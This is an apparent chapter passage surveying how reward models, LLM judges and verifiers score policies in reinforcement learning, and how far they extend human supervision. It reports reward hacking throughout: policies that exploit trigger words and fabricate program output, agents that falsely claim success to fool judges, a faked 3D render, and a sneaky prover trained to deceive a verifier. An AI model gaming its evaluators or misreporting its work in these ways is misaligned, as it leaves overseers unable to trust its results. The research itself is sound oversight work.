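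The checklist judge scored clearly lower than the reward model on the original RewardBench, with 80.7 against 89.9 on difficult chat, 88.5 against 98.1 on reasoning and 71.4 against 93.0 on safety. Yet the policy trained with the checklist judge followed instructions better. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that benchmark scores are only weakly linked to training results.

Some of the examples suggest a reason. The reward model scored two good sentences containing the word "dense" at 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scored them at 97.3 and 96.6. The judge without a checklist made the opposite mistake, giving full marks both to a correct Spanish translation and to a string of nonsense in several languages. The checklist judge scored these at 95.2 and 0. Viswanathan and colleagues think checklists direct training towards the whole instruction. For training, picking the better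 answer may matter less than judging it for the right reasons, though a handful of examples can't establish that.

Scoring the data took a lot of compute, about four days on eight H100 processors. Using five scores per question instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept much of the benefit, but the policies did worse on some of the more ambiguous constraints.

### Watching a robot

To judge whether a robot has completed a task, a model has to work out what happened from images, whereas a written answer can be read directly. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated this as answering questions about video, a method they called SuccessVQA. Their judge was Flamingo, a model with 3 billion parameters that takes images and text. It received eight frames from a clip of about seven seconds and a question such as "Did the agent successfully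 place the cactus left of the sofa?", and answered yes or no.

Human raters watched recordings of each episode and marked when the task succeeded, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The researchers cut the recordings into clips and fine-tuned Flamingo on the raters' answers, because its accuracy was close to chance without fine-tuning. They counted an episode in a simulated house as a success if the model judged any clip successful. For a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears, the model had to judge the task undone in the first clip and done in the last.

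They compared Flamingo with specialised detectors built for each setting, using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes and on failures so that guessing scores 50%. On familiar views of the gears, the specialised detectors scored 97% to 99% and Flamingo 82% to 96%. On pictures from a camera at the back, the specialised detectors fell to between 51% and 86%, while Flamingo scored between 76% and 91%. In the simulated house, Flamingo scored 59.3% on tasks that were new to it, compared with 49.9% for the specialised detector and about 88% for human raters. General training on images and text evidently helped with changes of scene, but a judge with 59% balanced accuracy would be a very poor source of reward for new tasks. The researchers trained policies with these detectors only as an initial test, and got similar results from Flamingo and the specialised detectors.

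They also worried that a large model would be too expensive to use during training, but that objection has weakened. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents an open judge with 27 billion parameters that reads the instruction and ten frames of an attempt, and outputs a probability of success. It takes 0.26 seconds per episode, or about $0.19 of processor time per 1,000 verdicts, excluding video preparation. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on 268 new episodes. The developer ran this test on a single model of robot, so it doesn't show that the judge would do as well on a different one.

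### Judging work on a computer

Agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard raise similar problems, except that a program can often check the result. However, such programs are rigid. Shi and colleagues describe a task in OSWorld 2.0, a test for these agents, that involves arranging a meeting. An agent that schedules the meeting successfully but with a small difference in timing or format scores zero, the same as an agent that does nothing. In another task, which requires compiling a checklist from ten files, one of the best models scores 0 and two weaker ones score 1.

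A judge can allow for such differences, but it has to read a lot. *MyPCBench* (2026) uses a judge for testing, not for training. The judge assesses each criterion separately, and each time it receives the task, the criterion, the agent's complete list of actions and every screenshot in order. Tasks have 6.5 criteria on average and an agent can take up to 100 turns, so judging one episode means going through a long series of screenshots six or seven times. People's standards enter through the criteria, which come with each task and were audited.

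Even a complete recording may not show whether the task succeeded. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) explains that a judge of this kind sees actions, tool results, replies and the final answer, but not the true state of the system. The recording also includes the agent's own claims. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on episodes from four families of models and found that they were easily fooled when an agent declared success after failing. The judges accepted these failed runs far more often than they rejected real successes.

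The software that prepares the judge's input can also cause mistakes. At Scale, the judge reads the agent's work, a reference answer and a rubric. Shi and colleagues gave it a financial memo that they knew to be perfect, and it awarded 0.5. The software had extracted the memo's text and tables but dropped the charts. The judge had marked the criteria about charts as met, even though it wrote that it couldn't verify them. Once a vision model had processed the charts, the memo scored 0.98. With the new set-up, the judge also detected that a leading model had drawn a loss as a gain, and lowered that model's score to 0.35.

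The programs had a serious weakness of their own. The company used coding models to write 603 of them, and all gave full marks to the reference answers. The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished work for each of 38 office tasks. None of the programs gave the corrupted work a failing grade. In 25 cases the score stayed at 1.0. In the other 13, a check caught the error, but the total score fell by only between 0.4% and 10.7%.

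The rubric formula keeps the drops small, because an error that breaks one criterion can lower the score by no more than that criterion's share of the total weight. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend a gate, which fails the whole piece of work if a central fact is wrong, and weighted scores for everything else. They start from rubrics written by people, turn the criteria that a program can check exactly into code, and leave the rest to a judge whose inputs a human expert has verified. The programs agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the criteria that the judge had passed. That figure excludes the criteria the judge had failed, so we can't tell from it whether the programs were too lenient on those.

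Another way to check a judge is to compare it with a different one. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trained an agent for caregiving using a large Qwen model's scores of whole episodes. A DeepSeek model with identical instructions then scored 2,000 episodes from the finished policy, and its rewards had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the Qwen model's. This makes it less likely that the policy had only learned to produce what one particular model scores highly, but two judges that read the same recording can easily miss the same thing.

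A judge can't assess some work from a recording alone. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the example of a 3D render faked by GPT-5.5, which a judge could catch only by opening the project and inspecting its geometry, and that requires using the software reliably. The same page cites OpenAI's results on GDPval, a test of professional work, where an automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. Some researchers now use agents as judges so that the judge can investigate for itself, and *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for these judges.

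### What developers disclose

Most of these experiments used small open policies, and they can't show which judges the leading developers use in training. The kinds of information that developers commonly publish can't show this either. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic lists sources of training data, such as feedback from users, and methods of cleaning it, such as removing duplicates, but such a list doesn't identify what supplied the reward. Anthropic describes its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 as a report on evaluations carried out before release, and testing a finished model doesn't measure how often the evaluator was wrong during training.

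Scale's account of the tasks it built for training is more specific about graders, but it omits the name of the production judge, the number of criteria behind the 99.5% agreement, and the results for any policy trained on these scores. Academic researchers have disclosed more. Gunjal and colleagues name their judge and publish its instructions, the weights and the rubrics, while Mahmoud and colleagues report how often each candidate judge wrongly gave or withheld credit.

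## How scores change the policy, and which scoring errors matter

An evaluator affects the policy only through the training algorithm, which turns scores into changes in the probabilities of the policy's outputs. How the algorithm does this determines how much damage a wrong verdict causes. In some experiments, the policy learned almost as much with 30% of the verdicts reversed as it did with an exact checker. In others, an evaluator that made few mistakes at the start completely ruined the policy.

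### The best policy for a given set of scores

Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. With the KL penalty described earlier, the usual objective is

average over *y* from π of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The number β sets the price of moving away from the starting policy π₀. For any fixed evaluator, exactly one policy makes this objective as large as possible:

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

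The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β), then divides by the total, *Z*(*x*), so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the definition of π\* into the objective gives β log *Z*(*x*) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same, so π\* is the best policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a single training step, with the current policy in place of π₀.

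The two answers about the head injury scored about 0.90 and 0.41. With β = 1, the best policy favours the better answer over the worse one 1.6 times as strongly as the starting policy did. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 125, so small differences in score can have large effects when β is small.

Under the formula, an answer that the starting policy would never write still has zero probability after training, whatever its score and whether it is an exploit or a correct solution. Answers with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. So if a judge gives only yes or no verdicts, and 5% of the answers it accepts at the start are false positives, 5% of the accepted answers will still be false positives under π\*, although the policy will write accepted answers much more often.

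In practice, training can favour some answers over others. Rad and colleagues analysed GRPO without the KL penalty in a simplified model where a policy chooses among a few types of answer. The correct type that is most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct types, because common answers appear in more groups and so get more of the updates. An exploit that the evaluator always accepts would presumably benefit in the same way if it started out more common than real solutions.

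### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Nobody can compute π\* directly for a language model, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer. Training has to work from samples. GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, expresses each answer's standing in its group as an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training pushes an answer's log-probability up or down in proportion to its advantage. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless sentence in a good answer gets the same push as the sentence that made it good. A clipping rule limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Lambert explains that when GRPO uses a KL penalty, it normally goes in the loss, not the reward. Rad and colleagues used no KL penalty in their experiments.

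Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and the evaluator accepts one. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the accepted attempt gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If the evaluator accepts six, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each accepted attempt then gets only +0.58, and the two rejected ones get −1.73 each. (These figures use the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by eight when computing the variance. Some software divides by seven, which gives +2.47 and +0.54.)

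A false positive therefore matters most on a hard prompt. If all eight attempts are wrong and the evaluator accepts one by mistake, that attempt gets +2.65 in a group that should have produced no update. If five attempts are right and the evaluator wrongly accepts a sixth, the sixth gets only +0.58. This fits the finding in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) that policies exploited language-model judges only on problems the policies could rarely solve. False negatives matter most on easy prompts. If all eight attempts are right and the evaluator rejects one, that attempt gets −2.65.

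Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates the difference. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips that step, so the lone accepted attempt gets 0.875 and each of the six gets 0.25, a ratio of 3.5 instead of 4.6. Even in ordinary GRPO, though, hard prompts don't dominate training, because the positive advantages add up to 2.65 when the evaluator accepts one attempt, 3.46 when it accepts six and 4 when it accepts four. Rad and colleagues likewise derive that a policy learns fastest on prompts it gets right about half the time. But when the evaluator accepts only one attempt on a hard prompt, that attempt gets all the positive advantage, so the update depends heavily on whether the evaluator was right to accept it.

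### Why an imperfect evaluator can still teach

Suppose an evaluator makes random errors, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. Let its false-positive rate be 0.2 and its false-negative rate 0.1. A correct answer then scores 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap between them, which would be 1 with a perfect evaluator, is

*J* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7

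Statisticians call this Youden's index, *J*. Averaged over many groups, right answers still score higher than wrong ones, but the gap is 70% of what it would be with error-free scoring. Gupta and Joshi point out that this scaling by *J* is exact only if the algorithm subtracts the mean without also dividing by the standard deviation, because the errors change the standard deviation too.

Rad and colleagues worked out what this implies for a whole training run. If *p* is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the scores, then in the simplest version of their model

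rate of change of *p* = −η · (*J*/σ) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Apart from the minus sign, *J* is the only factor on the right that can be negative, so its sign determines the direction. Wrong answers die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. With a *J* of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point. The paper's title refers to this claim that random errors change the rate of learning but not its fate.

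To test it, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with unit tests and reversed the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems on its first try. The results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, were:

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* | Solved on first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
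| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't test the stronger claim that noisy runs eventually catch up, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about that claim. The bottom row may look worse than the theory predicts, because the software gave zero to answers that ran past the length limit, which adds more false negatives as the policy gets worse.

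False positives do more harm than false negatives at the same *J*, and the equation may explain why. When a policy is right only 13% of the time, an evaluator that rejects 70% of correct answers accepts about 4% of all answers, while one that accepts 70% of wrong answers accepts about 74%. The first evaluator's scores vary much less (σ is about 0.19 instead of 0.44), so learning starts more than twice as fast. On a task that the policy mostly gets right, the equation predicts that false negatives do more harm, so false positives are probably worse only on hard tasks.

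A KL penalty makes random errors more harmful, because they shift the compromise at which the policy settles. With β = 0.5 and a perfect evaluator, a policy that starts out right 20% of the time should end at about 65%. With *J* = 0.7, the factor that multiplies the odds of a right answer drops from exp(1/β) to exp(*J*/β), and the policy ends at about 50% however long it trains.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied how errors are distributed within a group. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems, each with three unit tests, and scored it on 90 others with the correct tests. In their main experiment, each time a prompt came up, they reversed every test result for all attempts at it with probability *p*. Reversing the results flips the sign of each advantage, so the average advantage is again the true one multiplied by *J*, which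 here is 1 − 2*p*.

Without any reversals, the model averaged 0.890 late in training. When Plesner and colleagues reversed up to 20% of groups, the average stayed within one percentage point of that. It was 2 points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40% and above. Some of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and the researchers say that their results don't establish a safe level of noise.

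Reversing 10% of individual verdicts did more harm than reversing the verdicts for 10% of whole groups, though *J* is 0.8 in both cases. The best score was 0.864 with individual reversals, 0.891 with group reversals, and 0.900 with correct rewards. GRPO's arithmetic may explain the difference. If all eight attempts in a group fail and the whole group is reversed, all eight are marked as passes. Their scores are still equal, so the group has no effect on the policy. If each verdict has its own 10% chance of reversal, there is a 57% chance that at least one failed attempt is marked as a pass, and if only one is, it gets the full advantage of +2.65. The 0.864 score is based on only two runs, so its exact value is uncertain.

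### The model that collapsed

Language models can apparently learn mathematics from even worse rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for whole questions and trained with PPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.85% when none did. The model therefore made about 95% of the gain with a *J* of only 0.2. When 50% of the questions had reversed rewards, which makes *J* zero, it learned nothing.

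But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. *J* was 0.4 there, so the theory predicts slower learning and no collapse.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) suggests that the difference depends on what the model can already do. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-7B kept reasonable mathematics scores even with spurious rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B did not improve meaningfully. On some logic tasks that suited both models, both improved even with random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so a model that improves under them must be drawing on abilities it already has. The 72% from Qwen is therefore weak evidence that a poor evaluator can teach a policy something new, and Llama's collapse may better indicate what happens on tasks that are difficult for the policy.

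If designers know a verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates, they can try to correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed two such corrections for GRPO, and both improved reasoning under artificial and real errors. They also used an appeals mechanism to estimate the false-negative rate during training. If the errors are random, though, correcting for them does little more than speed up learning.

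Real errors are unlikely to be random in this sense. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between errors on answers to the same question, and found that the errors varied with the form of the answer. Some of that correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between questions. But if a checker tends to fail on answers in a particular form, a policy can learn to use or avoid that form.

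### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error systematic if it depends on the question or on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. They wanted to know whether such errors only slow training, as random ones do. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which can be checked exactly, and added controlled errors to the checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps each, using a method closely related to GRPO. At each step, the model made four attempts at each of 64 new sums.

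The researchers then tested each trained model on 500 further sums with the exact checker. The pass rate is the percentage of single attempts that were right:

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
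| Rejects right answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and the format error mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected a format, the policy stopped using it and then learned arithmetic as usual. The researchers also tested a more extreme checker that rejected every answer in English. It rejected nearly all correct answers at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. OLMo evaded the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both policies could escape these false negatives by changing their wording. If an evaluator rejects every correct answer on some subject, as Yue and Vance's judge nearly did with the capitals of former states, rewording doesn't help,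 and Egashira and colleagues expect training on that subject to plateau at best.

The false positives for near misses caused a plateau. Within about 50 steps, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave, so all four attempts at a sum usually got the same score and learning stopped. The policy had learned to get close and kept that skill, which is partly the same as the skill of getting the sum right.

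Rewarding the word "python" destroyed the policy, while rewarding "Certainly" did not, though both words look equally arbitrary. Rewarding a word also reinforced whatever tended to come with it. The model put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output, because it couldn't run the code. In one example, it gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

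To measure this, the researchers defined a pattern's conditional advantage as the average advantage that answers containing the pattern would have got from the exact checker. It is positive when those answers tend to be better than others and negative when they tend to be worse. The researchers then picked about 60 three-word phrases that OLMo used in 5% to 15% of its answers and trained a separate model for each, with a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase.

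Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau. "To the result", for example, had a value of 0.27, and training settled at a true reward of 0.68. When the value was negative, the outcome depended heavily on how common the phrase was at the start. "Reason step by" had a value of −0.13 and initially appeared in 12.8% of answers. The model trained on it ended up repeating its instructions and got almost nothing right (0.02). "Let me verify" had nearly the same value, −0.14, but initially appeared in only 5.9% of answers. It disappeared during training, and the model reached 0.89, about as good as with the exact checker. The outcome seems to depend on whether the phrase spreads before the model learns to answer correctly. An accepted phrase gains probability only while its acceptance rate is above the group's average, and once most answers are right, there is little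 left to gain. Lyu and colleagues use a similar idea, which they call exposure, to predict which flaw in a judge a policy will exploit first.

A checker's error rate on the untrained policy's answers is a poor guide to how well the policy will do after training. In one test, researchers halved the band of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it accepted only those above the correct answer or only those below it. The checker made fewer mistakes on the untrained policy's answers, but the trained policy did worse, especially when it was OLMo. A one-sided band seems to pull the policy's answers away from the correct one, whereas a two-sided band keeps the correct answer in the middle.

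The damage also depends on how reliably a trick works. When the checker accepted "python" 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word and learned almost normally. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python", so this error had no effect on it.

Next, the researchers used the exact checker for some of the steps. For the errors that caused a plateau, one exact step in ten restored most of the lost performance. For "python", checking that rarely only slowed the collapse, and an exact check every second step was needed to prevent it. In most cases the policy kept the trick despite the exact checks. It learned to include the trigger word and also solve the sum. The corrupted checker then accepted every answer and provided no learning signal, so all the useful learning came from the exact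 steps. If a slow, accurate check exists, using it on one step in ten is practical, but using it on every second step saves only half the time that checking every step exactly would take.

The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the task is narrow, and not every result carried over. The near-miss error had only caused a plateau in the other models, but the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 collapsed under most versions of it, perhaps because this model could already produce near misses and improving would not have earned it more reward.

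### From corrupted checkers to real evaluators

Almost all of these experiments start with an exact checker and add errors to it. This isolates the effect of each error, because the researchers know which verdicts are wrong and can measure true performance throughout. But a real judge has many faults at once that nobody has listed, some of which depend on the question and some on the answer.

The error rates on MATH-500 quoted earlier give a *J* of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language-model verifier, so both should be good enough to train a policy. However, those rates were measured on a fixed set of answers, and they can change with the model writing the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose success at rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as that model got stronger. At 17%, the false-positive rate is 83%, so *J* is positive only if the verifier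 rejects fewer than 17% of right answers. *J* is also defined only for yes-or-no verdicts, so it doesn't directly apply to rubrics that award partial credit.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on natural errors from unit tests too weak to catch every bug. Training didn't increase the share of false positives in any of three model families, and it reduced the share in one. Performance on separate problems stayed within a margin set in advance. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks where inspecting the tests could have predicted the problem. Weak tests can therefore be fairly harmless on average and still lead to bad work being rewarded on particular tasks.

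Plesner and colleagues came closest to testing a natural judge. They had a language model read each program and predict which unit tests it would pass, instead of running the tests. The policy started at 0.487. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it reached 0.871, not far below the 0.900 it reached with real test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct work, but the smaller one accepted more bad work. The researchers ran each judge only once, and each judge scored the answers of the policy it was training, so the results don't show which of the smaller judge's faults caused the worse result.

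## How far an evaluator extends human supervision

The judges in that experiment stood in for unit tests, but in practice developers usually build an evaluator to do judging that a person would otherwise do. People make two claims for such evaluators. The modest claim is that an evaluator saves labour, because people could judge every attempt but don't have to. The ambitious claim is that it lets people supervise work they couldn't judge themselves. An evaluator can save a lot of labour without supporting the ambitious claim.

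### What it saves

A hypothetical training run of 300 steps, with 256 attempts per step as in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, produces 76,800 attempts. At a minute each, people would need 1,280 hours to judge them all, or 32 forty-hour weeks. If people instead made 5,000 comparisons at a minute each, and developers trained a reward model on them, the comparisons would take about 83 hours. The reward model would then score about 15 attempts for every human comparison.

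Developers save more time if they reuse the evaluator. Ten runs with different settings produce 768,000 attempts, which people would need 12,800 hours to judge, while the comparisons still take only 83 hours. This assumes that the reward model remains accurate on whatever the new policies produce, which it often doesn't. People also have to check the evaluator, but judging one attempt in a hundred adds only about 13 hours per run.

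Much of the work that developers now want to train models to do also takes longer than a minute to judge. If each attempt is a report that takes half an hour to check, the same run needs 38,400 hours of judging, or roughly 19 years of full-time work for one person. Leike and colleagues also point out that a separate reward model lets developers swap in a more capable policy without teaching the goal again.

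The evaluator's computing costs are modest compared with the cost of paying people. At the speed and price that Chen reports for a robot judge, 76,800 verdicts would take about five and a half hours of processor time and cost about $15. Gupta and Joshi cite two set-ups for mathematics that combine a rule-based checker with a model. The first runs a small verifier only when the rules reject an answer, which makes each training step 6% longer. The second makes training 25.7% longer. The first improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and the second by 2.3, although these figures come from different studies. A judge that reads every attempt at length would cost more, but its cost would have to rise enormously to match that of people.

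The modest claim therefore seems right wherever people could have judged the attempts and the evaluator judges them about as well.

### When checking is easier than doing

A reward model learns its raters' mistakes too, as in the case of the robot that only appeared to grasp an object. The ambitious claim therefore also requires that evaluating an outcome be easier than producing the right behaviour, which Leike and colleagues openly assume is true for many tasks. For example, the person who compared the backflip clips could recognise a good flip without knowing how to control the robot's joints.

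Mathematics offers clearer examples. Suppose a map shows 100 towns and the roads between them, and someone wants a round trip that visits every town exactly once. In the worst case, the time that known methods take to find one grows exponentially with the number of towns. But anyone can check a proposed trip by following its 100 roads. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form the class NP, and problems that are quick to solve form the class P. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which Leike and colleagues take as support for their assumption. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives more practical examples, such as integration. Finding a formula for an integral can be very hard, but a program can test a proposed formula by comparing numerical values at a few points.

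Judging an answer is not always easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues give the example of yes-or-no questions. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether a bridge will hold, judging that answer takes as much work as answering the question. They suggest asking the model for an explanation too, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

A claim that the map contains *no* round trip is harder to check, and nobody knows a quick way to do it in general. Many judgements of quality have the same form, such as "this program has no security holes" or "this medical answer leaves out nothing important". An evaluator can reject the work after finding one flaw, but to accept it, the evaluator must be confident that there are none. Training needs evaluators to accept good work as well as reject bad work, so the analogy with NP applies to only part of their task.

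Even an exact check may cover the wrong thing. In the programming language Lean, a small program called the kernel can verify every step of a mathematical proof. Gupta and Joshi point out that the kernel only certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended. They cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

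### Recursive reward modelling

Sometimes a person can't judge the finished work but could judge it with help. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for such cases in 2018. The idea is to train assistants on tasks that people can judge, then use these assistants to help people judge harder tasks. One of their examples is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. With an invented first step to complete the example, the procedure looks like this:

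1. People train assistants to do small jobs, such as recalculating a table or summarising an earlier paper. They compare attempts at these jobs without help. The comparisons train a reward model, which then trains the assistants.
2. People train a reviewer, an agent that reads a research paper and reports whether the experiments were sound and the results new. To compare two reviews, a person needs to know which criticisms are correct, so the assistants recalculate the disputed table and summarise the earlier work. The person's comparisons train a second reward model, which trains the reviewer.
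3. People train the research agent. They compare its papers with the reviewer's reports in hand, and these comparisons train a third reward model, which scores papers during training.

The research agent could then help people judge something larger, such as a whole research programme. A person makes the comparisons at every stage, but assistants do a growing share of the work needed to make them. The reward models still save labour, but only the assistants extend what the person can judge.

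Each assistant's job has to be simpler than the task it helps to judge, and together the assistants have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the data are real, the research agent can invent data without losing reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for what the division leaves out. They describe the method as an instance of iterated amplification, a scheme in which a person with AI assistance supplies the training signal for the next, more capable system.

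They also justify it with an analogy from logic. An ordinary evaluation asks whether there is a proposal *x* that passes a test φ, written ∃*x* φ(*x*). With one assistant, the question becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is a paper, *y* is any objection to it, and φ(*x*, *y*) is true if the person decides that the paper survives the objection. If the reviewer always finds the most damaging objection, the person has to consider only that one to know whether the paper survives them all. The person could then accept good work without having to search for objections themselves. But this is guaranteed only if the reviewer is perfect, and training may not produce a reviewer that is close to perfect. If the reviewer misses a flaw, the person may be more confident in a bad paper than they would have been without help.

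Errors may also accumulate across levels. If each of five levels independently spoiled 5% of the judgements passing through it, only 77% would come through unspoiled. Leike and colleagues call error accumulation an important open question and suggest that training could correct itself, for example by using several agents together or training agents to look for one another's mistakes. They argue that if errors stay within bounds at each level, one could show by mathematical induction that the whole hierarchy is sound. They don't claim to have shown that errors do stay within bounds.

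The suggestion of using several agents looks weaker now than it did in 2018. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading language-model judges whose errors overlapped so much that together they were worth only about two independent votes. Even many agents may well miss the same flaws if they are built from similar models.

Critics also asked whether the person at the top of the chain is reliable. Someone who judges familiar cases well may judge badly when the material is strange or an assistant is persuasive. The researchers agreed that this mattered but considered it outside the paper's scope, which was to align one agent with one user. That limit is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the method, since every reward model in the chain learns from that person's decisions.

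### Experiments with assistance

By 2024 researchers at OpenAI had tested simpler forms of assistance. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about work from his time there, Leike (2024) describes an attempt to train a model to point out flaws in computer code. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding tasks and wrote down what they had done. The researchers then used these answers to train a critic through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

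The critic missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did. Leike roughly estimates that matching this improvement with a larger model would have taken 30 times as much compute in the initial training. However, the bugs in this test came from the same source as those in the training data, so the test favoured the critic.

A separate experiment tested whether a critic makes people more accurate, which is what matters for supervision. People had to tell correct programs from incorrect ones without running them or writing tests, while the researchers knew the answers from hidden tests. People with the critic's help did better on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance, so a critic can evidently become much better at finding planted faults without measurably improving people's judgement. Leike calls the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hopes that a stronger critic would give a clearer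 one.

The other experiment trained models to write solutions that are easier to check. It used three models and school mathematics problems. An honest prover tried to solve each problem and convince a small verifier that its solution was right, while a sneaky prover tried to convince the verifier of a wrong solution. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Leike describes the training as messy and brittle, but it worked surprisingly well. Over successive rounds, people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became faster and more accurate, although the provers had trained only against a small model.

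When the researchers trained a prover only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. This is a serious problem for the ambitious claim, because it suggests that ordinary training can make a policy's work harder to check as the policy improves. People may be able to judge a task at the start of a run but not by the end. Training for checkability avoided this, but the resulting model solved considerably fewer problems than it could have. Leike suspects that the mistake was making the model think and write for the verifier at the same time. He suggests letting it think first and then write out a clear solution, which his team had not tried.

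These experiments needed answers that the researchers already knew. Leike discusses how to measure progress when nobody knows the answers. Researchers can hire experts to check the judgements of less expert people, but eventually they will run out of experts who know enough. They can also insert a flaw into a piece of work, even one that no one can judge, because the altered version is almost certainly worse than the original. However, planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

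### From weak teachers to strong students

Researchers could rely on a model to learn the right standard from imperfect labels instead of helping people to judge. A capable model might already be good at recognising correct answers, so that a few rough judgements are enough to get it to use that ability. OpenAI's researchers tested this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels for half the data, then had it label the other half. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels and, for comparison, separately on the correct labels.

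In a hypothetical example, a small model is 60% accurate and a large one reaches 80% when trained on correct labels. If the large model is trained only on the small model's labels and scores 75%, it has made up three-quarters of the difference, whereas a score of 60% would only match its teacher. Outperforming the teacher in this way is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

On a range of ordinary language tasks, students clearly outperformed their teachers, even when the student's initial training had used about 10,000 times as much computing as the teacher's. But in reward modelling, which matters more here, students did hardly better than their teachers, however large the students were. Leike sees this as some evidence that training on human preferences won't scale once models know much more than the people who supply the judgements.

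He also cautions that the experiment is an argument by analogy, since people differ from small models. He adds that at the time of the talk, people could usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good, so they weren't yet weak supervisors of this kind.

### Better models make mistakes that are harder to see

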